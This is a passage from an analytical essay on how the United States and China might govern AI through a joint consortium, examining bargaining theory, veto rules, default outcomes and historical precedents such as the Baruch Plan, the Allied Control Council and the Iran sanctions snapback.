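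The stronger side could try to make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might commit itself not to abuse a decisive advantage over its adversaries. This looks very hard if the adversaries are confident that the United States will gain such an advantage and abuse it. It looks more manageable if they are unsure, because modest reassurance may then be enough to keep them from attacking. Uncertainty wrecks bargains when each side overrates its own chances, but here it would help to preserve the peace.

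Goldstein and Salib would rather keep the balance of power from shifting. They propose a joint laboratory called OpenSeek that would be the best in the world and give both countries its models. The two would also split the computing capacity for running those models about equally. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could let the other catch up at any time by sharing its own. A joint laboratory would make it harder for either to share an inferior version and keep the good one. If this worked, neither country would have to fear the other's next breakthrough. The two countries would still have to decide what to train and how carefully, and with equal power neither could force a decision.

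### Three states and no stable majority

Adding members creates a different problem. Suppose three states have a gain of 100 to divide, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. A and B agree to take 50 each and leave C with nothing. C offers A 60 and keeps 40. B, now left out, offers C 50 and keeps the other 50. A can then win back B or C with a better offer, and so on.

No division of the 100 would end this. Any two states that together get less than 100 could take the full 100 and do better, so a stable division would have to give at least 100 to each pair: A and B, B and C, and A and C. Adding these up counts each state twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 150, but only 100 is available. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no coalition can overturn the core, and here it is empty. Even an equal three-way split can be overturned, because any two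 states could take 50 each instead.

The computing shares in Plan A's 2040 happen to fit this pattern. The United States has 35%, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. If bargaining power followed computing capacity and the rest of the world acted as a bloc, any two of the three would outweigh the third. Davidson worries about a violent version, in which Europe has caught up and joins China in an acceleration that the United States can't stop alone.

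The three states would not necessarily keep switching partners, because switching damages trust and some pairs would find it hard to work together. The argument also applies best to things that states can divide, such as chips, money or access to models. If three states wanted limits of 3, 5 and 7 and had nothing else to trade, then whatever other limit was proposed, two of them would prefer 5. But states nearly always have something else to trade, and then an outsider can't predict from their relative strength which two will form a coalition.

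### What a balance of power does secure

Balance-of-power theory is narrower in scope than people sometimes expect. In their 1989 book *The Balance of Power*, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. A system of states has system stability if no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has resource stability if wealth and power can shift between states only through differences in economic growth. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook likewise ask when competition alone, with nobody to enforce agreements, keeps every state sovereign.

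The first kind of stability can exist without the second. Suppose A, B and C have resources of 40, 35 and 25, and the side with more resources wins any war. A and B could conquer C and divide its resources so that each had 50, and neither could then conquer the other. C can prevent this by giving A 10. A then has 50 without fighting, and B and C together have the other 50, which is enough to hold A off. C survives with 15. It could instead have given B 15 and survived with 10. C survives in both cases, but the balance of power doesn't determine how much it gives up or to whom.

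A balance of power between the United States and China might similarly keep both countries independent and inside a consortium. But it would not guarantee that they would ban continual learning or set the capability ceiling at any particular height.

### The Concert of Europe

Europe's great powers tried something similar after Napoleon's defeat. In 1815 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to hold regular meetings on their common interests, and France joined them in 1818. The arrangement, known as the Concert of Europe, had no voting rule, and its treaties did not specify what would happen when the five disagreed.

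Belgium was one of its successes. The powers had joined it to the Netherlands in 1815 as a barrier against France, and in August 1830 the Belgians revolted. The Dutch king asked for help, and Tsar Nicholas I of Russia was ready to send troops. Many French politicians wanted to annex Belgium, while French diplomats suggested partitioning it. Britain was determined to keep France out of Antwerp. The five powers met in London in November, accepted Belgian independence in December, and then made the new country permanently neutral. When the Belgians offered their throne to a son of the French king, the king refused under British pressure, and they chose a German prince with British connections instead. The Dutch king fought on and accepted the terms only in 1839, but the great powers never went to war with each other.

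Someone who knew the balance of power in August 1830 could probably have ruled out a French annexation of Belgium, because Britain would have fought to prevent it. Independence, partition and a return to Dutch rule were all still possible. The Belgians avoided a return to Dutch rule partly by luck, because Poland rebelled against Russia in late November and tied down the tsar's army.

On Spain, by contrast, the Concert made no joint decision, so France, which was willing to act, went ahead without one. When revolutionaries forced a constitution on the Spanish king in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to suppress such revolutions, and Britain rejected that claim. The powers met at Verona in 1822 and still couldn't agree. France invaded Spain the next year with the sympathy of the three eastern monarchies and over British objections.

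In 1853 Austria, Britain, France and Prussia tried to settle a quarrel between Russia and the Ottoman Empire. They agreed on a text that Russia accepted, but the Ottomans wanted changes and Russia refused them. By March 1854 Britain and France had entered the Crimean War against Russia. These four states and Russia had kept the peace over Belgium through the same loose method of consultation, but it failed here.

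All five great powers were still independent in 1914, with Prussia at the centre of a united Germany. This fits the theory's prediction about survival. The results of their disputes varied, which is also consistent with the theory, since it doesn't predict them. The Concert isn't a pure test, however. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that the settlement of 1815 worked because the powers accepted common norms and restraints, and much less because of a balance of power. If he was right, power alone might have produced even less agreement than the Concert did. The commitment problem was also present during the century. A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war".

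### Why some bargaining models predict a single result

The best objection to this argument is that bargaining sometimes has a predictable outcome. In a model the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two fully informed bargainers immediately reach one predictable deal. If bargaining by relative power works the same way, a forecaster with good information could predict what the consortium would do, even without a written rule.

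In Rubinstein's model, two people take turns proposing how to divide a cake, and each refusal delays the deal. Suppose a share of the cake tomorrow is worth 90% of the same share today. If the proposer always gets *x*, the other person can refuse, propose tomorrow and get *x* then, which is worth 0.9*x* now. The proposer therefore has to offer 0.9*x* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − 0.9*x*, and *x* is about 53%. As the time between offers shrinks, the split approaches 50/50. Neither person can get more by holding out, because the other knows that someone who expects a given share tomorrow will accept slightly less today. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006) gives a short proof that the best and worst results either person can expect are the same, so no other credible outcome exists.

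Patience is a source of power in this model. If A loses 5% of the value with each round of delay and B loses 10%, A gets about 69% if it proposes first. The model is hard to apply to the United States and China because no one can say which of them would suffer more from a month's delay in approving a training method.

But the result depends heavily on the exact form of the delay costs. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a version in which each round costs each side a fixed amount. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, A proposes first, and each round costs A 1 unit and B 2 units. A gets all 100. If the costs are reversed, A gets 1. If they are equal, many outcomes are possible, and some involve long delays. The first two cases each have a unique outcome, but a forecaster whose small error reversed which side had the higher cost would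 predict almost the opposite division.

Two models can also predict different splits from the same balance of power. For the gain of 100 with disagreement payoffs of 40 and 20, Nash's formula gives a 60/40 split. The model of alternating offers gives 50/50 if the bargainers are patient and each can walk out after refusing an offer. A's threat to leave for 40 isn't credible when staying brings 50, so only a disagreement payoff above 50 would change the split. If talks can collapse by accident, the split is 60/40 again, because A's higher disagreement payoff then matters in every round. Talks between Washington and Beijing could end in a walkout or an accidental collapse.

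AI rivalry meets some of Rubinstein's conditions. As long as nobody else catches up, only two states' consent really matters. Both lose something when agreement is delayed, and either can make a counteroffer. They can also trade chips, money and market access, which gives them more options in a dispute over a training method than permitting or banning it.

Binmore and colleagues show that if two very patient people can divide a dollar only into whole cents, any division can be an equilibrium. They think this matters little in most negotiations over money, because people usually divide money more finely than they measure their own patience. But a choice between "permit" and "ban" is far coarser than cents, so the problem matters more there. States can still compromise by drawing lots or taking turns, and Fearon mentions Mafia families that shared out construction contracts by lottery. Powell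 replies that a lottery settles a dispute only if the loser accepts the result, and a state that has just lost one may still think it would do better by fighting.

The condition of full information clearly fails, because each government knows things about its own models, plans and fear of AI that the other doesn't. But better information wouldn't always bring agreement. Powell points out that Britain learned more about Hitler's aims during 1939 and concluded that it would rather fight than satisfy them. A Chinese government that could see every American experiment might likewise discover that the United States was closer to a decisive advantage than China had feared.

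Rubinstein's bargainers also do nothing to each other between offers, and what they are dividing remains available. The United States and China would go on training models, buying chips and changing export rules while they negotiated. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* examines bargainers who, until they agree, also play a second game in which each can affect the other's payoff. If they are patient enough, many outcomes can be equilibria, and agreement can be slow even though both are fully rational and have perfect information. Some of these games still have only one equilibrium, in which the bargainers agree immediately, but a forecaster would need to know the payoffs in detail to tell whether the two powers were playing one of them.

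If Europe or India became a third power strong enough to matter, the deal would be even harder to predict, because full information would no longer be enough. Ray explains a result by Maria Herrero and Avner Shaked for three people who take turns proposing how to divide a cake. If a share tomorrow is worth more than half of the same share today, there is an equilibrium in which one person asks for the whole cake and the others agree, because anyone who refused would get nothing in the next round. Changing who is rewarded and who is punished can support all sorts of other divisions, including wasteful ones.

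Finally, Rubinstein's model needs a fixed procedure. Binmore and colleagues assume that the way of reaching agreement is "clear-cut and unambiguous", meaning that the bargainers know who makes each offer, who replies and when someone may leave. Small changes to these rules can invalidate the result. For example, if a bargainer can walk out immediately after the other refuses its offer, it can present the offer as final, and the other believes this in some equilibria but not in others. Two presidents on the phone have no such rules. A treaty could fix the order of proposals, the time for replies and the point at which a member may leave. That would make bargaining between two members easier to predict, but the negotiators would already have written much of a decision procedure.

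## Vetoes

A veto is one member's power to block a decision. The simplest procedure two rival powers could write into a treaty gives each of them a veto, so that nothing changes unless both agree. In a larger group, a unanimity rule gives every member a veto, while a selective veto belongs only to certain members and lets a majority overrule the others.

The Council of the League of Nations needed a unanimous vote to make decisions. In October 1931, thirteen of its members voted to give Japan a deadline for withdrawing its troops in Manchuria, but the resolution failed because Japan voted against it. The League's successor, the United Nations, gave vetoes only to the five permanent members of its Security Council: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The Security Council originally had eleven members, and most decisions needed seven votes, including those of all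 five permanent members. None of the other six could block a decision alone, but any five of them could together, because the permanent members needed two more votes to reach seven.

### Why great powers ask for vetoes

At the San Francisco conference of 1945, four of the Security Council's permanent members issued a joint statement explaining why they wanted a veto. *Article 27*, a United Nations study of the Council's voting, reproduces it. They would carry most of the burden of keeping the peace, and they thought nobody could expect them to act on a decision they had opposed. They also wanted to be able to block investigations, because even one that looks harmless can begin a chain of events that ends in sanctions or war.

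The four governments accepted that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully. But a party may still vote on sanctions and the use of force, so a permanent member can always block those measures against itself. The veto also doesn't apply to procedural questions, such as what goes on the agenda. The four governments foresaw arguments about which questions were procedural, and they claimed a veto over that decision too.

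Van der Merwe and Hadshar write in *Research note on the UN Charter* that an American veto at the UN was close to inevitable because Congress insisted on one, and that the Soviet Union then had to have one too. Washington and Beijing would probably both insist on vetoes in an AI consortium. A government that can block any new rule takes less of a risk by joining, since the other members can't use the consortium against it. But if its rivals have vetoes too, it can't use the consortium against them.

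### What two vetoes lock in

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defines a "veto player" as any person or group whose agreement is needed to change the existing policy. On the scale from 0 to 10, State A wants 3 and State B wants 7. If each has a veto, both are veto players.

Suppose the existing limit is 5. A would like to move to 4, but B would veto it, and A would veto a move to 6. The same is true of every limit from 3 to 7, so the consortium keeps whatever limit in that range it starts with.

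Now suppose there are no limits, so the existing policy is 0. That is three steps below the limit A wants, so A will accept anything between 0 and 6. It is seven steps below the limit B wants, so B will accept any limit on the scale above 0. Both would therefore gain from any limit between 0 and 6. Since both prefer 3 to anything lower, they should end up somewhere from 3 to 6, but the veto rule doesn't determine where.

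According to the textbook chapter *Veto Players*, predicting what such a system will do requires knowing who can make proposals, as well as how many veto players there are and what they want. If only A can propose and B can only accept or refuse, A proposes 3 and gets exactly what it wants. If only B can propose, it proposes slightly less than 6, and A accepts because it dislikes this a little less than having no limits. The outcome can therefore shift by almost three steps depending on who proposes, even with the same two states and the same vetoes.

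| Existing limit | Limits both would accept | Result if A proposes | Result if B proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 3 | about 6 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 3 | about 4 |
| 3 to 7 | none but the existing one | no change | no change |
| 9 | 5 to 9 | about 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 to 10 | about 4 | 7 |

Surprisingly, the table shows that B, which wants strict limits, does better when it makes the proposal if there are no limits than if there is already a limit of 2. With no limits, A is desperate enough to accept almost 6, but a limit of 2 is close enough to what A wants that it refuses anything above 4. A cautious government might therefore reject a modest first agreement because it would weaken its position in negotiating a stronger one.

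These results depend on a refusal being final. If A could refuse 6 and propose 4 the next day, the two would be making alternating offers, as in Rubinstein's model, and the outcome would again depend on their patience. The results also leave out side payments. B might accept a limit of 4 instead of 5 in return for chips or access to models, so vetoes lock in a policy only when the members have nothing else to trade or can't agree on terms.

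A third veto player makes change harder only if it wants something outside the range that the first two already block. If State C wants 5, the limits from 3 to 7 stay locked. If C wants 1, every limit from 1 to 7 is locked. When the existing policy is 0, C will also refuse anything above 2, so A and B can no longer adopt a limit of 3, which both would have accepted. If a consortium started with no limits and gave every member a veto, its limits could therefore be only as strict as its least worried member allowed.

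### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international body in which no country could veto punishment. On 14 June the US representative, Bernard Baruch, asked the UN Atomic Energy Commission to back a new Atomic Development Authority, which would control nuclear production and research worldwide and carry out inspections. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

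Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto punishments for breaking the rules. Otherwise a great power could promise not to build bombs, build them anyway and then block any action against itself. Baruch also argued that the consequences of a violation would come too soon to allow a long debate. The veto would still apply to the Security Council's other business.

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with his own plan. It would have banned atomic weapons and required countries to destroy all existing ones within three months, as Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021) recounts. On 24 July he rejected Baruch's plan. The new authority would have decided by majority vote, and the United States clearly had the majority, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United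 Nations* (2021).

If State A has a reliable majority, it can set the limit at 3 on the scale, whatever State B thinks. B might accept this if it were the only decision, since 3 is better for B than 0. But B would also have to accept whatever the majority decided later. In the Soviet case, those later decisions could have included which Soviet plants to close and whether the Soviet Union had broken the rules.

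Even Baruch's supporters became impatient. Most of the Commission's twelve members opposed his demand for an immediate vote, and he had to make a first concession, according to Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*. The Commission voted on 30 December. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and that the text still ruled out a veto over punishments. Gromyko objected again that ruling out this veto violated the UN Charter.

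Nobody voted against the plan that day, although van der Merwe and Hadshar write in their note's timeline that a Soviet veto defeated it then. In June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the Commission's recommendations. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Soviet Union probably would not have signed even if Baruch had given way on the veto. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Baruch's plan would have opened the Soviet Union to foreign inspectors and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier American version, thought promising punishment added nothing to a treaty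 and made Soviet acceptance very unlikely. Punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would probably have meant war under any voting rule.

### Governing Germany by unanimity

While they argued about atomic energy, the same powers were trying to govern Germany together. After its surrender in 1945, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France each occupied a zone. Their four commanders formed the Allied Control Council in Berlin, which dealt with matters affecting Germany as a whole. All four had to agree to every decision.

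The Control Council achieved a lot at first. It repealed Nazi laws, dissolved the Nazi Party and set rules for trying war criminals. In April 1946 it banned applied research in nuclear physics and other military fields, and put German research under supervision. It even agreed on how much steel Germany could make, which was one of the most disputed questions. Britain wanted a higher limit than the Soviet Union did, and in March 1946 the four powers settled on a capacity of 7.5 million tons a year. They could agree even though each had a veto because, as in the example that starts from 0, none of them wanted to leave things as they were.

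The four powers occupying Germany did worse when one of them preferred the existing situation. The American, British and Soviet leaders had agreed at Potsdam to create central German departments for matters such as transport and finance. France hadn't been at Potsdam and feared a reunited Germany, so it vetoed the departments in the autumn of 1945.

After a veto in the Control Council, each commander could still set policy in his own zone. In May 1946 the Americans stopped sending reparations from theirs. The Americans and British merged their zones economically in January 1947, and that August they raised the steel limit in the merged zone to 10.7 million tons a year. On 20 March 1948 the Soviet commander, Vasily Sokolovsky, demanded to know what the Western powers had discussed in London about a West German state. When they didn't tell him, he ended the meeting and walked out, and the Control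 Council never governed again. By the end of June the Western powers had introduced a new currency in their zones and the Soviets had blockaded West Berlin.

An AI consortium might go the same way if its members could veto common rules but do as they liked at home when there was no common rule. Each veto would then give the other members another reason to make their own policies. The four powers also had an advantage that an AI consortium would lack, because they were regulating a defeated country rather than themselves.

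### MIRI's Executive Council

A veto blocks more when the treaty already forbids the dangerous activity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft written for MIRI, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country could block them. Smaller runs would need no approval.

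Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council can add members, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that fewer governments have to agree to each change. It sets overall policy, adopts the budget and approves inspections of suspected sites. Under other articles, it also amends the agreement and decides whether a member has broken it. All its "proactive" decisions require consensus, and a proposed change fails without it. The Council can invite other countries to join its debates, but they have no vote.

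A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. It tracks chips, monitors how data centres use them and keeps a list of permitted training methods. It can also order a pause in a training run that shows worrying results, and grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology. The Executive Council appoints its head, the Director-General, for a four-year term that can be renewed once, and can recall that person early. Scher and colleagues chose this structure so that the technical body could act quickly, but any member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions.

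The two-thirds rule in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would give each member of a two-member council a veto, since both votes would be needed to reach two thirds. In a council of six, four members could overrule the other two.

The Director-General could have more influence than the job title suggests, because most technical changes begin as the technical body's proposals. If A and B were the Council's two members and the existing limit were 0, the Director-General could propose anything from 3 up to almost 6 and expect both to accept it. Both powers would therefore care strongly about the appointment, and each could block it. Article III doesn't provide for an acting head if they can't agree on one, or for a fallback budget. "No change" is a clear result for a training limit, but for a budget it could mean last year's amount or no money.

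### Changing a limit in an emergency

Suppose researchers discover how to train a model with 10²³ operations that would previously have needed 10²⁴. The Director-General thinks waiting would be dangerous and lowers the ban to 10²³. Article III allows time-sensitive changes like this when inaction poses a security risk. The new limit takes effect immediately and lasts thirty days.

The Director-General's change to the ban needs the approval of both the United States and China to last beyond 30 days. If either country thinks the Director-General has overreacted, it can withhold approval, and the ban returns to 10²⁴ on day 31.

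The draft is unclear about whether a Council member could veto an emergency change before thirty days have passed. One clause gives every member a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no exception for emergencies. Under another, emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days". The commentary on Article III supports an immediate veto, since it describes the body's decisions as having to survive one, but a Director-General could cite the thirty-day clause in reply. Article III also doesn't prevent the Director-General from issuing the same emergency change again on day 31. Negotiators could fix both problems with a sentence each.

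A government that wanted to raise the limit merely to allow more capable models could not use the emergency power, which covers only dangerous delays. It would have to use the ordinary procedure, under which either power could veto the change immediately.

The veto could also weaken the power to pause a training run. Suppose both sets of inspectors approve an American run, and the model then starts to behave in worrying ways. The technical body orders a pause, but the United States can veto it. The Chinese inspectors could have refused permission before the run began, but the article on training gives them no separate power to stop it later.

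### Inspecting a suspected site

Now suppose American intelligence suspects that China is hiding a data centre. Under the draft, the case would go through these steps:

1. Washington can ask Beijing for an explanation. Beijing has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. Washington can also request a challenge inspection, meaning an inspection of a suspected site at short notice.
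2. The Executive Council considers the request. Because it decides by consensus, China can stop the inspection here.
3. If the Council approves, China must give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, American officials can watch the site and check people and vehicles that leave it.
4. China and the United States must both approve the inspectors, which gives China another chance to cause delay. To make this harder, the technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors.

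The second step is the most serious problem, because the suspect can vote on its own inspection. The draft has no rule like the Security Council's requirement that a party to a dispute abstain from some votes. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty bars both the accuser and the accused from voting, and an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it.

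If the suspected site were in Brazil, Brazil would have no vote and could object only to the inspectors. But the United States or China could still use a veto to protect it. Inspections would therefore work best against countries without an ally on the Council, and worst against the two countries with most of the world's computing power.

The draft partly offsets this by letting both powers gather their own intelligence and requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with them. Each would probably know a good deal about the other without a challenge inspection. But if the United States concluded that China had broken the agreement, the Council could make an official finding only with China's consent.

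The draft also allows "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage of AI projects to military strikes that destroy hardware. A state may take them as a last resort if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. It doesn't need the Council's permission. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but a Council member could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues hope that the Council would rule fast enough for states to wait before acting. In a serious dispute between the United States and China, however, the Council might never rule. The outcome would then depend on what each country was willing to do to the other, as it would without a Council.

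### When blocking is useful

Critics usually object that vetoes cause paralysis. By May 2026, 118 of the UN's 193 members supported a French and Mexican proposal for the Security Council's permanent members to hold back their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, according to WFM-IGP's *Reviving Article 109*. France was the only permanent member that had committed to this.

Vetoes make an agreement hard to change, which may suit a consortium meant to limit AI development. Scher and colleagues regard this difficulty as an advantage of their agreement, because one government under pressure from its AI companies couldn't loosen the limits alone. Vetoes also don't stop changes that every member wants. If a serious accident convinced both powers that the limits were too weak, they could tighten them the same day.

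The value of a second veto depends on how much worse it is to allow a dangerous training run than to block a safe one. Suppose companies propose 100 runs, of which 10 are dangerous. Each government recognises a dangerous run 80% of the time, but also wrongly objects to 20% of safe ones. If one government decides alone, it allows 2 dangerous runs and blocks 18 safe ones. If either government can block a run, and they make their mistakes independently, on average they allow only 0.4 dangerous runs but block about 32 safe ones. The second veto is worth having if allowing a dangerous run is more than nine times as bad as blocking a safe one. That is easy to believe if the danger is human extinction, but not if it is a badly behaved chatbot. If both governments relied on the same flawed safety test, the second veto would stop fewer of the dangerous runs that the first government missed.

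In this calculation, the runs are illegal until both governments approve them. If they were instead legal until both agreed to a ban, the same governments with the same error rates would let an average of 3.6 dangerous runs go ahead, more than if one government decided alone. In AI 2040's dispute over continual learning, this rule would have let China keep the method legal everywhere.

The defence of vetoes works only if the initial limit is strict enough and stays that way. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a two-year deadlock over the limit, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had previously taken nine times as many, and after four years, 81 times as many. The draft restricts AI research to slow this trend. If the restrictions didn't work well enough, a government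 that preferred looser limits could in effect get them by vetoing stricter ones.

The two powers also have to agree on a strict starting point, and the prospect of vetoes may make this harder. In 1998 Fearon argued that states bargain harder over an agreement's terms when they expect it to last. If A and B know that any limit from 3 to 7 will be almost impossible to change, each has more reason to hold out for its own figure before signing, and the limit stays at 0 while they do.

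## What happens when no decision is taken

While two governments argue about a limit on AI, companies either keep training models or stop. A treaty can specify which happens if the consortium takes no decision. This default can matter more than the voting rule.

If a treaty lets companies train any model they like until both powers approve a pause, either power can keep development going by withholding approval. If the treaty instead bans training until both powers approve it, either power can do the same to block development. The voting rule is identical in both treaties, so the result of a deadlock depends on what the treaty allows by default.

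In a larger council, the default matters more when a decision requires more votes. Suppose nine members vote on whether to pause, and nobody abstains. There are ten possible splits, from zero votes in favour to nine. If five votes are enough to decide either way, one side always wins and the default never applies. If a decision either way needs six votes, the default applies when four or five members want the pause. If all nine must agree, it applies in eight of the ten cases. With only two members, each holding a veto, the default settles every disagreement they can't resolve by bargaining.

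### How the default shifts the bargain

Suppose State A wants a limit of 3, State B wants 7, and each can veto any change to the default. If the default is 0, they could settle anywhere from 3 to 6. If the default is 10, a full halt, it is seven steps from what A wants but only three from what B wants, so B rejects anything below 4. Both prefer 7 to anything higher, so the range becomes 4 to 7. If the default is 5, it stays at 5, because any change would move it further from what one of them wants.

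Under Nash's formula, moving the default from 0 to 10 moves the limit from 3 to 7, even though the ranges 3 to 6 and 4 to 7 overlap a good deal. With a default of 0, A's gain from a limit *x* in the range is 6 − *x* and B's is *x*, and the product is largest at 3. With a default of 10, the gains are 10 − *x* and *x* − 4, and the product is largest at 7. In both cases, the state that minds the default less gets exactly the limit it wants.

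These results are extreme because each step away from a state's ideal counts as equally bad. If the harm grew with the square of the distance, the formula would give about 3.7 and 6.3. That is still a large shift, given that both states' wishes and votes are unchanged.

Both governments would foresee this, so they would fight over the default while drafting the treaty. A has an advantage because without a treaty there would be no common limits. If A expects a strict default to produce a limit of 7, it will refuse to sign, because 7 is four steps from its ideal and 0, the result without a treaty, is only three. It would accept a treaty that fixed the limit at 5, which is two steps away. B could get a strict default only by offering A something else, or by convincing A that a world without limits is worse than A had thought.

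### Two ways to order an inspection

Two arms control treaties have opposite defaults for inspecting a suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Under its article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. The Council's deliberations must not delay the inspectors, who may arrive at the accused state's border on as little as 12 hours' notice.

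Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council approve it within 96 hours of the request (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). Otherwise, preparations for the inspection stop. The state requesting the inspection must also base its request on technical evidence, such as readings from the treaty's network of monitoring stations.

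Neither treaty lets the accuser or the accused vote. The chemical weapons council has 41 members, so it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection. Starting one under the test-ban treaty takes almost the same number.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Votes needed to change that | 31 of 41 | 30 of 51 |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
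| Support the accuser needs, if both parties sit on the council | 9 members who won't vote to stop it | 30 members who vote for it |

In an AI consortium with only two council members, the default would decide every dispute. If the United States accused China of hiding a data centre and neither could vote, every inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule because nobody could vote to stop it, while none would go ahead under the test-ban rule because nobody could vote to approve it. The MIRI draft would have the same result as the test-ban rule, because it requires consensus and lets the suspect vote.

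A treaty can also change the default partway through an inspection. The official text from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the test-ban treaty, requires inspectors to report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to end it. But the inspectors need a majority in favour before they can drill or stay beyond the normal 60 days. If they recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless two thirds of the council objects. An AI treaty could similarly let inspectors enter a data centre and count its chips by default, but require a vote before they examine a company's models.

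No state has ever used either procedure. The test-ban treaty is not in force. All 44 countries on a list must ratify it first, so any of them can block it by doing nothing. The United States and China are both on the list, and neither has ratified it.

The chemical weapons rule has been in force since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, confirmed in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. It says this is because the drafters had a different security and political environment in mind. Members have instead asked for ad hoc missions, which the OPCW has sent to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere.

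A default in favour of inspection leads to an inspection only if some state is willing to make an accusation. The accuser takes a risk, because the council later reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and can consider making it pay some of the costs. The rule may still have deterred cheating, since a suspect can't count on blocking an inspection. But no state has used the rule in almost thirty years, so there is no evidence of what would happen if the suspect were a great power and refused to let inspectors in.

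### The Iran snapback

States have used a reversed default against a government that had powerful friends. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, Russia and China, to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

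The Western powers worried that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could veto the new Council resolution needed to bring the sanctions back. Resolution 2231 dealt with this through a clause known as the snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this. Either Britain or France could have restored the sanctions alone, by sending the notification and then vetoing the resolution to continue the relief.

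The snapback clause could be used only until 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. If nobody had used it by then, the sanctions would have ended for good. Inaction therefore favoured Iran until someone gave notice, after which it favoured Iran's accusers.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. They said Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions* (2025). They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

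The approaching default put pressure on Iran. On 10 September the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, announced an agreement with Iran on resuming cooperation. But the agreement had no deadlines, and nobody could check within the 30 days whether Iran was complying. The three European governments continued with the process.

On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. The resolution needed nine votes and received four, with nine against and two abstentions. According to the American representative in the United Nations' record of the meeting, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the sanctions would return after 27 September unless the Council acted further. Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin on 26 September. The clause then worked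 as its drafters had intended, without anyone needing to use a veto.

Russia, China and Iran refused to accept the result. They had already called the notification "null and void" in a joint letter on 2 September. They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the clause by siding with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, and by keeping some of their own sanctions on Iran. They also complained that the Europeans had skipped a step. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, explained that the deal had a separate 35-day procedure for resolving disagreements, and that a participant could use the snapback only after that procedure had failed. Britain replied that the clause required only a notification from a participant.

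The same clause had already caused a dispute in 2020, when the United States tried to use it two years after leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany then agreed with Russia and China that only a current participant could give notice, and the sanctions stayed off. In both years, a government claimed to have triggered the default, others denied it, and the resolution didn't name anyone to settle the question. The two cases differed in how many other governments recognised the claim.

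### A default that still needed votes

To enforce the restored sanctions, the Council needed a working sanctions committee and a panel of experts to report violations. The snapback clause did not reverse the voting rules for either. By mid-2026 the committee had no chairman because the Council's members couldn't agree on who would lead its committees, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In April, China and Russia apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the panel.

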